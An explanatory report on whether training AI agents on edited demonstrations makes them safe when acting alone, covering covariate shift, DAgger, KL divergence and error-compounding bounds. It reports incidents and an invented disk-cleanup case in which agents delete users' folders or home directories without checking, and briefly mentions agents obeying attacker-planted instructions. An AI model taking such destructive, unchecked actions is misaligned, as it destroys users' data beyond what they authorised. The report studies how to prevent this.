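# Do Rewritten Demonstrations Make AI Agents Safe When They Act on Their Own?

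## What a rewritten demonstration is, and what acting on-policy means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools. It runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result, and chooses its next step. A rewritten demonstration is a record of one such run in which a person or a model has replaced unsafe or mistaken steps with safe ones. Developers then train an agent to imitate the corrected record, hoping it will behave just as well when it works alone.

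Such repair is also used outside safety work. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) repairs low-quality tool-use records and mixes them with good ones for a first stage of training. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) takes runs that failed on safety, such as those where the agent obeyed an instruction that an attacker had planted, and turns them into corrected targets.

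The worry about the method is that the agent did not produce the corrected record. In use, the agent acts in situations that its own earlier steps created, including its mistakes, but the editor has removed those mistakes from the training data. How much this matters depends on the details of the training.

### The policy and its training loss

A run proceeds in turns. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write x for the task, aₜ for the agent's action at turn t (its reasoning and its tool call together) and oₜ for what the environment returns. The history is everything the agent has seen when it chooses its action at turn t:

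sₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

The policy, π(a | s), is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each next action a given the history s. A trajectory is the full record of a run, and a rollout is a trajectory that the agent produces by acting on its own.

An action is a string of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to raise the probability of each token in a given target text. For a target action with tokens y₁ to yₘ, the loss is

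L = − Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | s, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

The loss is zero if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall.

Much of a trajectory is text that the agent did not write. Trainers leave this text out of the loss with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that switches the loss on or off for each token. In *NeoHorse-1* (2026), which trains an agent on recorded interactions, the mask is zero for system instructions, tool specifications, user messages, tool results and everything before the user's latest request. It is one for the agent's current reasoning, tool calls and their arguments, visible replies and the token that ends a response. *ACC* (2026) describes masking tool results as standard practice. The masked text stays in the context, so later tokens still depend on it, as *Davinci-Tool* (2026) spells out for its own training loss.

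Training masks tool results because an agent that learned to predict them would learn to invent its environment's responses, a failure that Verma (2026) warns against in *What Broke & Why*. Verma also describes how the mask can fail silently. The chat template of the Qwen3.5 models lacks the markers that Hugging Face's TRL training library uses to find the agent's tokens, so the trainer may compute the loss over no tokens while the loss curve looks plausible. A team with this bug could easily conclude that its safe examples had no effect.

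A mask can also cover some of the model's own words. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with question answering, masks the model's first answer if it was wrong, but leaves it in the context. The model learns to criticize and revise a wrong answer without learning to give one. Anyone who edits agent runs similarly has to decide whether to mask each step they left unchanged, because training on an unmasked careless step makes the model more likely to take it.

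### A folder deleted at turn 6

Agents sometimes delete things they should not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports a handful of cases in which that model, running without a sandbox, mishandled the variable for a temporary directory and wiped the user's home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's Claude deleted an entire data folder from the developer Sebastien Guillemot's disk, which freed 700 GB but also erased a week's work.

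This report uses an invented case of the same kind throughout. A user tells an agent that the disk is almost full and asks it to free up space. The agent measures disk use (turn 1), lists the largest folders (turn 2), clears a download cache (turn 3), compresses some old logs (turn 4) and measures again (turn 5). At turn 6 it deletes a 60 GB folder called "old-runs" without looking inside. The folder held the only copy of a year of experiments. An editor later replaces turn 6 in the record with a version in which the agent lists the folder's contents with their dates and asks the user whether it can delete the folder.

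The rest of the original record no longer fits, because it contains the environment's responses to a deletion. The editor can cut the record at this point or make up a response. For executable tasks, a better option is to reset the environment to its starting state and run the corrected trajectory in it, as Yin and colleagues do.

At turn 6, the trainer has a history (the request and turns 1 to 5 with their outputs) and a target (the check and the question). Training makes that target more likely after that history. The deletion becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible actions must sum to one. It doesn't appear in the edited record, and no term in the loss penalizes it directly.

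The trained agent now works alone on somebody else's full disk. Its first five turns probably won't match the record exactly. It might delete the logs instead of compressing them, or never list the folder sizes. By turn 6 its history differs a little from anything in the training data, and it has to keep checking before it deletes anyway. A run in which the agent deletes a folder without checking is harder to handle. At turn 7 it sees the output of its own deletion. A good agent would stop, tell the user and look for a backup. But the editor removed every history of this kind from the data, so the agent wasn't trained on what to do next.

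A difference between the histories an agent sees in training and those it sees in use is called covariate shift. It leads to compounding error, in which one mistake brings the agent into unfamiliar histories where further mistakes are more likely. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, describes a model that makes an early mistake its teacher never makes and then drifts farther and farther from the states it saw in training. In the worst case, the damage grows with the square of the number of turns.

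### Who produced the history, and who produced the action

Each training example for an agent pairs a history with an action, and the two can come from different authors. Li and colleagues use this to put the main training methods into one formula. Call the model in training the student, and the model or expert it learns from the teacher. Leaving aside an optional penalty for moving too far in one update, each method adjusts the student so as to maximize the average of

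w(s, a) · log π(a | s)

where the method determines the source of the histories s, the source of the actions a, and the weight w. The table below gives their entries in words and adds two rows for rewritten demonstrations.

| Method | Source of the history | Source of the action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's trajectories | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| DAgger | Student, or student and teacher mixed | Teacher | 1 |
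| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | Teacher's log-probability of the action minus the student's |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student | Advantage: how much better than expected the action turned out |
| Rewritten demonstration, first edited turn | Agent that made the original run | Editor | 1 |
| Rewritten demonstration, later turns | That agent and the editor mixed | Editor, or the agent where its step stands | 1 |

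DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is an older imitation learning algorithm. The student acts, the teacher records what it would have done at each history the student reached, and the student trains on those labels. In Li and colleagues' version, both the student and the teacher can execute turns. The teacher executes every turn in the first round of data collection and, on average, 60% of turns from the third round on, so the student only partly produces even the late histories.

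The table shows that a rewritten demonstration looks just like a DAgger example at the first edited turn, a similarity that the phrase "off-policy data" can obscure. If the model in training is the one that made the disk run, it produced turns 1 to 5 itself, and the editor acts as the teacher who labels turn 6. The methods differ at turn 7. DAgger leaves the student's deletion in the history and asks the teacher to label turn 7 as well, where the label is to report the deletion and look for a backup. The editor of a demonstration removes the deletion, so turn 7 follows a careful step that the student did not take. DAgger also collects new runs after each update, whereas an edited dataset normally stays fixed while the student changes.

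On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning share both sources but differ in the weight. A reinforcement learning trainer might give the whole disk run a single reward, low because the user lost data, and it would take many repeated runs to show that turn 6 caused the loss. In distillation, the teacher's probabilities give every token a score, including the tokens that spell out the deletion.

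The table omits one combination, a teacher's history followed by a student's action. A developer can produce it by replaying the first turns of a stored expert run and letting the student continue. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that the student's action does not make the replayed history student-generated. The student gets no practice with situations it created, at least until its continuation has run for some turns.

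### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Distillation needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and otherwise depends on the order in which one takes them. With q for the teacher's probabilities and π for the student's, after the same history s:

Forward KL: KL(q ‖ π) = Σₐ q(a | s) · log( q(a | s) / π(a | s) )

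Reverse KL: KL(π ‖ q) = Σₐ π(a | s) · log( π(a | s) / q(a | s) )

Forward KL averages over the teacher's actions and is large when the student gives little probability to things the teacher often does. Reverse KL averages over the student's actions instead, so it is large when the student often does things the teacher would hardly ever do.

For safety the difference can be considerable. Suppose that at turn 6 only three actions are possible, with these invented probabilities:

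| | Ask the user | Look inside | Delete unchecked | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Student A | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Student B | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Student B is closer to the teacher by forward KL, even though it deletes the folder without checking one time in ten. Forward KL averages over the teacher's actions, and the teacher almost never deletes, so the deletion gets almost no weight. By reverse KL, the other student is closer. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would score zero on both measures, but in practice the match is imperfect, so the choice of measure matters.

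SFT corresponds to forward KL. Song and Zheng show that the cross-entropy loss against a teacher's probabilities equals forward KL plus a term that the student cannot influence, and training on actions sampled from the teacher is equivalent on average. Thinking Machines use reverse KL for on-policy distillation, but reverse KL does not by itself make a method on-policy, because a trainer can compute either divergence after any history, whether or not the student produced it. Switching to reverse KL on a fixed set of edited records would leave the covariate shift unchanged.

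### On-policy, off-policy and off-model data

On-policy data are samples from the current version of the model in training, under the prompt it will see in use. All other data are off-policy. Off-policy data include text that a different model wrote, which is called off-model, and text that the same model wrote under other conditions.

*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a LessWrong post, describes training models on their own off-policy answers. Each model answered questions under a system prompt that told it to talk like a pirate, and was then trained on those answers under a normal system prompt. The answers are off-policy because no model talks that way unprompted, yet training on them did little or no harm to the models' abilities, except on an instruction-following test that penalizes the pirate style. Training on another model's answers often did substantial harm to mathematical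 problem solving. How far a text is from the student's own habits seems to matter more than whether it is off-policy.

Rewritten demonstrations can be on-policy or off-policy. Yin and colleagues call their method on-policy because the model that failed also writes the repair. But its prompt for the repair includes the failed run and an automatic checker's scores, neither of which a deployed agent has. By the definition above, the repairs are same-model but off-policy. The training loss also keeps the repair prompt as context, so the safe behavior still has to carry over to a prompt that contains only the task. *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) has a model redo tasks using a private plan, then leaves the plan out of the training trajectory, so the student imitates actions it chose using information it will not have.

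Recalculating token probabilities does not make old data on-policy. Some reinforcement learning software accepts stored runs from another model, and engineers can compute the probability the student assigns to each stored token so that the update formula is well defined. Verma recommends this as a technical fix but adds that the runs still came from the other model. Recalculation also doesn't restore the student's own runs from earlier in training, which were on-policy when collected but become off-policy as the student changes.

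### Three meanings of "safe"

The claim that training on rewritten demonstrations produces safe behavior can mean that the agent acts safely when given the edited histories. To test this, we can give it the request and the first five turns from the edited disk record and see whether it checks and asks. This is a fixed-prefix test, which supplies a prepared history and scores only the next step. SFT trains the agent to do exactly this, so a good score is the least we should expect.

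A stronger claim is that the agent is safe on its own histories for the same tasks. This requires a free-running test, in which the agent receives only the request to free disk space, acts from the start, and is judged on the whole rollout. The scoring rule in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) suits this test. A detector looks for a forbidden event after every action, and one hazard at any step makes the whole trajectory unsafe. An agent that checks "old-runs" at turn 6 but deletes another folder without checking it at turn 9 has failed. Danger can also depend on the history, as OpenAI found when its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions after encountering a user's edits in the middle of a rollout. OpenAI responded by simulating a user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning and rewarding the model for leaving those edits alone.

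The most ambitious claim is that the agent is safe even on kinds of task that the edited records didn't cover. For example, the records might all be about disks, and the new task might be resetting a code repository or closing old customer accounts.

Covariate shift, in the sense that imitation learning gives the term, concerns safety on the agent's own histories. The probability of reaching a particular history shows why:

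P(sₜ) = P(x) · Πᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ) · Env(oᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ), for i from 1 to t − 1

P(x) is how often the task comes up, and Env is the environment's probability of returning each observation. When the agent takes over from the editor on the same disk tasks, only the π factors change. On-policy data fix this mismatch because the π factors in training are then the agent's own. A new kind of task changes P(x), and usually the tools and their outputs too, regardless of who produced the training data. Caution may therefore fail to generalize to such tasks even when the data are fully on-policy. An agent could practice on thousands of its own disk cleanups until it always asked before deleting a folder, and still overwrite a colleague's work with a forced push the first time someone asked it to reset a branch.

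## How imitation errors grow with the length of a task

The claim that damage can grow with the square of the number of turns predates language agents. It comes from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn to act by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell derived it in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) and tested two remedies on a 3D racing game and Mario Bros. Theorists have since found assumptions under which damage grows more slowly than the square, and others under which it grows exponentially. How well rewritten demonstrations work on long tasks depends on which of these assumptions they satisfy.

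### Where the square comes from

Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. For safety, we might charge 1 for every step at which the agent does harm or leaves earlier harm in place. A student learns to copy an expert. On histories that the expert produced, the student picks a different action from the expert's with probability e, averaged over the steps. A fixed-prefix test on held-out demonstrations measures this kind of error. Write J for the expected total cost of a run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

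J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²e

The argument is short if the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action after the same history. As long as the student has agreed with the expert at every step, its history is one the expert could have produced, so the measured error rates apply. The chance that the student has disagreed at least once by any given step is therefore at most the sum of the error rates so far, which is at most Te. After a disagreement, the measured error rates no longer apply, and in the worst case the student incurs the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step. So each of the T steps adds at most Te to the expected cost, for a total of at most T²e.

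Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, derive the quadratic growth in error from the limited number of demonstrations. If the environment has S possible states and the learner has N demonstrations, then in the hardest cases the learner has a chance of about S/N at each step of meeting a state where it never saw the expert act. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is about tS/N, and adding this up over all T steps of the task gives a total expected error of roughly ST²/N.

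If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error in a 50-step task is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If it recovers from every error immediately, the expected number of bad steps is 0.5. If it never recovers from its first error, step t is bad with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and the expected number of bad steps over the whole task is about 11.

| Steps | At least one slip | Bad steps if every slip is recovered at once | Bad steps if the first never is | T²e |
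|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 200 | 87% | 2 | 114.3 | 400 |

Going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies the number of bad steps by 5 if the agent recovers from its mistakes and by about 20 if it doesn't. This faster growth slows in longer runs because the number of bad steps can't exceed the total number of steps. From 100 steps on, the bound is at least as high as that total, so it gives no useful information.

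Some problems do show quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues quote an example from sequence prediction, due to Kääriäinen, in which the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4e) + 1/2. This is the expected count if each slip makes all later answers wrong until another slip makes them right again. With an error rate e of 1% and T = 50 steps, it is about 9.4 mistakes.

Still, T²e is a worst case. An agent may behave well after a mistake, and a language model may have learned in earlier training how to act after a history that its demonstrations never covered. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, says that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets when it acts. When a robot fails, the survey recommends checking data coverage, training choices and distribution shift before blaming supervised learning itself.

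### DAgger and recoverability

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to keep errors from growing with the square of the task's length. In DAgger, the expert labels the histories that the student reaches. After each round of labeling, a new student trains on the data from all rounds so far, and at the end the algorithm returns the student that did best in validation.

The benefit comes from measuring the error on different histories. Let e now be the student's error rate on the histories that it produces itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

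J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uTe

To prove this, suppose the student acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes the run. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the student disagrees with the expert at that step, and it then adds at most u. Going from an all-expert run to an all-student run takes T such moves, and each adds, on average, at most u times the error rate at its step.

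The constant u measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues note that u does not grow with the length of the task if the expert can return within a few steps to roughly the states it would otherwise have been in. In the disk example, an agent that clears a cache the user wanted to keep can download the files again. If every mistake takes at most five steps to fix, the bound for 50 steps and a 1% error rate is 2.5 bad steps, compared with 25 from the quadratic formula.

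DAgger guarantees only that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the students satisfies the linear bound, up to a constant, with e replaced by the error of the best single policy on the pooled data. That error can be large if the student is too weak to copy its teacher. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, but a neural network's training loss is not strongly convex in its weights. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect linear growth for language agents but does not prove it.

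### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If the agent deletes "old-runs" at turn 6 of a 50-turn task, and we add a penalty of 1 for each turn at which the data are missing, the mistake adds 45 even if a perfect expert takes over at turn 7. Here u is almost as large as T, so uTe is almost T²e again. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the guarantee is no better than that of ordinary supervised imitation.

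It may be more natural to count the loss of the data only once. An expert's label for turn 7 can't restore the lost experiments. If each step has a 1% chance of an irreversible harmful action, the chance of harm over 50 steps is about 39%, whether or not the agent knows how to react afterwards. To keep it below 1%, the chance per step must be below about one in 5,000.

The student's own histories can still be useful before the irreversible step. An agent that has deleted some old logs that the demonstration compressed reaches turn 6 with an unfamiliar history, which may make it more likely to delete the folder. Expert labels on such histories could lower that risk. This inference from the formulas suggests that, for irreversible harm, the most valuable runs to label are those that have gone slightly off course but haven't yet done any damage.

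Rajaraman and colleagues report that, in the worst case, error still grows with the square of the task length T even if the learner can query the expert throughout. If the learner knows in advance how the environment responds to every action, it can plan how to recover from mistakes, and the worst-case growth falls to T to the power of 1.5. A language agent has some of this knowledge because it has read a great deal about what shell commands do, but it does not know which folder holds a user's only copy of a file.

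Counting disagreements also ignores how much harm each one does. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) give the example of a student learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate. Because DAgger treats all disagreements alike, it may favor a student that drives off the cliff at once and agrees with the expert from then on. Similarly, an agent that deletes the folder at turn 6 and then apologizes exactly as the expert would for the rest of a 50-turn run has only one disagreement, while an agent that asks first but later uses three commands the expert wouldn't have chosen has three. SFT on a fixed set of records has the same weakness, since its loss does not depend on how much harm an action does.

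In their remedy, AggreVaTe, the student acts up to a random step and tries some action there, and the expert completes the run. The student then learns to choose actions after which the remaining cost is low. This requires letting the agent try harmful actions, so our agent would have to be trained in a sandbox. The costs can also be misleading because they are measured with the expert in control. If the expert can drive safely along a narrow road between cliffs, taking that road has a low cost even when the student is bound to fall off.

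### When longer tasks need not be worse

Many people concluded from the square that learning from fixed demonstrations, known as offline imitation, is inherently worse on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this does not follow. "Behavior cloning" is the imitation learning term for supervised training on an expert's actions. Let J now stand for expected total reward, so that higher is better. Given n expert trajectories, with probability at least 1 − δ,

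J(expert) − J(student) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The length of the task does not appear in this formula. The result rests on these assumptions:

- Training minimizes the log loss, which is the loss that SFT uses.
- The expert is realizable. If Π is the set of policies that the student could become, the expert's own policy is one of them.
- The total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. If R stays fixed as T grows, so does the bound. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly.
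- The complexity of the policy set, log |Π|, does not grow with T. This is plausible if one network chooses the actions at all steps, whereas a separate policy for each step would make log |Π| proportional to T.
- The data are n complete runs of the expert in the real environment.
- The expert is deterministic.

The proof avoids the square by counting runs instead of steps. Let d be the chance that the student and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. This chance is the same on the expert's runs as on the student's, because the two share the same history until they first disagree. The lost reward is therefore at most R times d. The log loss of a whole run is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's actions, so minimizing it fits the student to the distribution of whole runs. By standard results on maximum likelihood, d is then at most about 8 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

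This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who keep the error rate per step fixed as the task grows. Foster and colleagues instead keep the number of demonstrations fixed, and longer demonstrations contain more examples. If going from 50 steps to 100 cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one error stays at 39%.

The paper also proves that online methods, which can query the expert, cannot beat the offline bound on every problem that satisfies the assumptions, although they can on some. For any number of trajectories n and any task length T, there is a problem with only two states and two actions on which every method, online or offline, loses a reward of at least a constant times T/n. This is true even though one wrong action loses at most 1 if the expert then takes over. In one of the paper's examples where online methods do better, the expert's first action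 follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action corrects any mistake. DAgger quickly learns the correction without learning the first action, while an offline learner has to learn the complicated pattern. Something similar might hold for agents, since the way an expert explores a disk could be hard to copy and unimportant, while checking a folder before deleting it is simple.

If the expert is stochastic, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, but for a fixed R it still doesn't depend on T. If the expert is not realizable, the effect of T depends on how one measures the mismatch. The factor of T can return if the measure is the share of steps on which even the best available policy errs.

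Foster and colleagues gave each student in their experiments the same architecture as its expert, so the student could in principle represent the expert's policy exactly. On Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, the shortfall did not grow noticeably as the task went from 50 to 500 steps, and on the Atari game BeamRider it shrank. It rose slightly with length in a simple driving task, and clearly in a task where a small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order. They explain the clear rise by the more complex policy needed to close longer strings, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did increase with length. This is consistent with the theorem but not very reassuring for language agents, because the bracket task was the only one of the four that involved generating text, and long agent tasks are also usually more complicated than short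 ones.

### Learning from an expert who makes mistakes

The theorem did not explain why developers often found that on-policy distillation beat SFT even when the student and the teacher had the same architecture, so that realizability was not an obvious problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the teacher's mistakes are the reason. In its model, the expert follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step, and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The student sees only this noisy expert but has to do as well as the good policy.

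Let h be the squared Hellinger distance between the student's runs and the clean expert's, a measure that is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the student learns offline from n noisy runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

h ≤ (1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^−(T+2) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here κ limits how much probability the noise can put on an action relative to the policies under comparison, wherever those policies might take that action. For deterministic policies, κ is 1. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially in T, with the factor (1 − η)^−(T+2). With 10% noise, this factor is about 240 for 50 steps and about 46,000 for 100. With 1% noise, it is only 1.7 for 50 steps and 2.8 for 100, so the problem becomes serious once the noise rate is well above 1/T. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid this exponential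 growth in the worst case, even if it is given the exact noise distribution.

If the student can act and ask the noisy expert what to do at each state it reaches, they obtain a very different bound for an algorithm called NAIL. On average over the training process, and again up to a constant factor,

h ≤ T / (1 − η) · √(log |Π| / n)

The number of runs now grows with T², so doubling the length of the task multiplies it by 4. With offline learning and 10% noise, going from 50 steps to 100 multiplies it by about 190. Offline learning may still be better for short tasks or when mistakes are rare, because its error shrinks as 1/n, while NAIL's shrinks only as 1/√n.

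The gap arises because a slip changes the rest of the run. With 10% noise, only about one expert run in 200 gets through 50 steps without a slip, so the student rarely sees what the expert would do without noise in the late states of such a run. A student that acts for itself can reach those states more often as it improves, and the expert's advice at each state is still good 90% of the time, even if the expert might have slipped before reaching it.

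NAIL's bound assumes that the learner knows the noise rate and distribution. For unknown noise, Sriraman and colleagues have a guarantee only if the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one action. The number of runs needed then doesn't depend on T.

Their first experiment trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running total after each number. In the noisy condition, the expert replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. About 0.3% of its demonstrations were correct throughout. SFT learned nothing from them, and standard on-policy distillation also failed with both forward and reverse KL. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. With a noise-free expert, SFT learned faster than the other methods, as Foster and colleagues'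 theory predicts.

NAIL differs from standard distillation in that the student always picks its most likely token when producing its runs, instead of sampling. A sampling student makes more mistakes, and in this experiment the teacher's advice is random after any mistake by the student. So training on the student's own runs worked only when those runs reached states where the teacher's advice was still useful. At some intermediate task lengths, a little noise helped SFT, possibly because it showed the student some states off the usual path.

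The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The teacher was the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version, which solved 9% of the problems before training. In the clean condition, the teacher sampled at temperature 1 and solved about 60%. In the noisy condition, it sampled at temperature 4, which often produced random characters, and solved none. With the clean teacher, all the online methods did much better than SFT, and the two forward-KL versions reached about 40%. The student may have been too small to copy its teacher, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of noise. With the noisy teacher, SFT and standard distillation scored zero, while the reverse-KL version of NAIL improved on the untrained student. The forward-KL version failed according to the paper's main text but succeeded according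 to its appendix.

These experiments support the theory in a setting built to match it. Neither involves tools, and a teacher whose work turns to gibberish after one mistake is much less useful than a careful human editor. Still, given the exponential bound, anyone who claims that edited records avoid this problem needs to explain why.

### Do edited trajectories satisfy the assumptions?

None of these papers deals with edited trajectories, so everything in this subsection is inference.

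Some of Foster and colleagues' assumptions fit this setting well. SFT uses the log loss, and one network chooses the actions at every turn. If we judge each run only as safe or unsafe, the total reward is at most 1, however long the task is.

The assumption that the data are an expert's own runs is harder to satisfy, because the edited disk record has two authors and neither would have produced it alone. But since the state is the whole history, we can define a composite expert who takes each action after a given history as often as that action follows it in the edited records. If the real environment would have returned the same tool results with the same frequency, this expert's runs would look like the records, and the theorem could apply.

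That condition fails if the editor makes up the folder listing at turn 6. It can also fail when every tool result is genuine. If the editor replaces an unchecked deletion only when the folder turned out to matter, every unchecked deletion left in the records is harmless, which would not be true for any policy acting in the real environment. Masking causes a different problem. If the trainer leaves the unedited steps out of the loss, training does not push the student to match the composite expert on those steps, so the bound on disagreement over a whole run no longer follows.

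Realizability is also doubtful. An editor who has read the whole run may know, when rewriting turn 6, that a folder holds the only copy of a year's work. A policy that sees only the first five turns can't reproduce decisions that depend on that knowledge. It can learn the good rule of asking before deleting any large folder, but only if the editor applied that rule consistently.

A student that copies the composite expert perfectly is still only as safe as that expert. Foster and colleagues don't assume that the expert performs well, and their theorem limits only how much worse than the expert the student can be. If the editor misses some unsafe steps, but we want the student to behave as if the editor had caught them all, we are in the situation Sriraman and colleagues describe.

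Editing has an advantage here. Suppose the original agent takes a careless step 10% of the time and the editor repairs nine out of ten of those steps, leaving 1%. If the model behind the offline bound applied, the bound's factor for a 50-step task would fall from 240 to 1.7. This benefit requires the run to continue properly after each repair. If the editor instead cuts every record at the first careless step, only about one record in 200 lasts all 50 turns, and late turns are as scarce as with the noisy expert.

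The mistakes that remain are also unlikely to be random. An editor who doesn't know that a forced push can destroy a colleague's work will miss every forced push, and the student will learn to make them as part of the expert's policy. Sriraman and colleagues point out that when the noise is unknown, it may be impossible to tell the clean expert's policy apart from the noise. Asking the same editor to label the student's own runs wouldn't help.

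It is also unclear how useful the horizon-free bound is for a large model. If every setting of a billion 16-bit weights counts as a separate policy, log |Π| is about 11 billion. With 10,000 edited records and R = 1, the bound on the lost reward is then nearly 9 million, though the loss can't exceed 1. This crude count surely overstates the difficulty, since fine-tuning reaches only a small part of these policies, but Foster and colleagues leave open what should replace it in general.

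More fundamentally, their guarantee works by keeping the student on the expert's path for the whole run, so the student does not need to know how to get back. This covers an agent that matches its edited records closely enough, but one that still deletes a folder like "old-runs" in one run out of twenty needs to know what to do afterward.

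## Why an agent that is safe step by step can fail in a full run

The quadratic bound describes only the worst case, so theory can't tell us how a language model behaves after its own mistakes. Researchers have measured this, first in generated text and later in simple arithmetic and household tasks. Few of these measurements concern safety, but they show what single-step tests can miss.

### Exposure bias and the dispute over its size

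A language model normally learns by predicting the next word of a text that somebody else wrote, which is called teacher forcing. In use, it has to continue its own text, and the resulting covariate shift is called exposure bias. In 2015, Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling, which replaces more of the true words in the training history with the model's own predictions as training goes on. Ranzato and colleagues, who gave exposure bias its usual definition, used reinforcement learning instead.

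Many other remedies followed, although hardly anyone had measured how much harm exposure bias does. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019; later *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*) tested this by having a model continue both real Wikipedia articles and passages it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the model should write much better after the real text, and that advantage should grow with the length of the passage. But automatic quality scores differed by about 1% at most, and the gap did not grow between 20 and 60 words. Human raters also found a gap of about 1% in quality, and about 3% in how well the continuation fitted what came before.

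Larger distortions did more harm. When the researchers replaced 30% of the words in a real passage with random ones, the quality of the model's writing fell by about 10%. But when the model continued a passage whose words had been shuffled, its writing improved again as it went on. He et al. call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps errors from accumulating.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They compared the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with an "expert", a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They measured how far the two models' probabilities differed, first on real text and then on text that GPT-2 had written from 20,000 prompts. When GPT-2 always picked its likeliest token, its total error was 60–70% higher than it would have been without accumulation. With ordinary sampling the excess was 39%,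 and with more random sampling 25%. How GPT-2 picks tokens doesn't affect its error on real text, so the differences between these figures must come from the text it had generated.

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Arora and colleagues call the growth in error nearly quadratic, but over 500 tokens they found at most 1.7 times the minimum error, while the quadratic bound allows about 500 times. The study by He and colleagues used ordinary sampling and much shorter passages, both of which should make accumulating error harder to detect. The expert in the later study may also be unreliable at scoring the repetitive text that GPT-2 tends to produce when it always picks the most likely token.

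Arora and colleagues also examined perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts real text one token at a time, which is in effect a fixed-prefix test. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on real text but only 0.40 with the average error on GPT-2's own text, so it was a poor guide to the free run.

### Models that follow their own bad example

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. A dictionary in the prompt gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word and adds its number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make later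 turns count as incorrect.

Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. At a constant accuracy of 99%, a model would have an even chance of completing 68 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best of these models, fell below an even chance within 15 turns, and its accuracy on individual turns declined as the run went on.

Accuracy could decline because the history gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which shows the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that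 a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will tend to follow a history full of errors with more errors.

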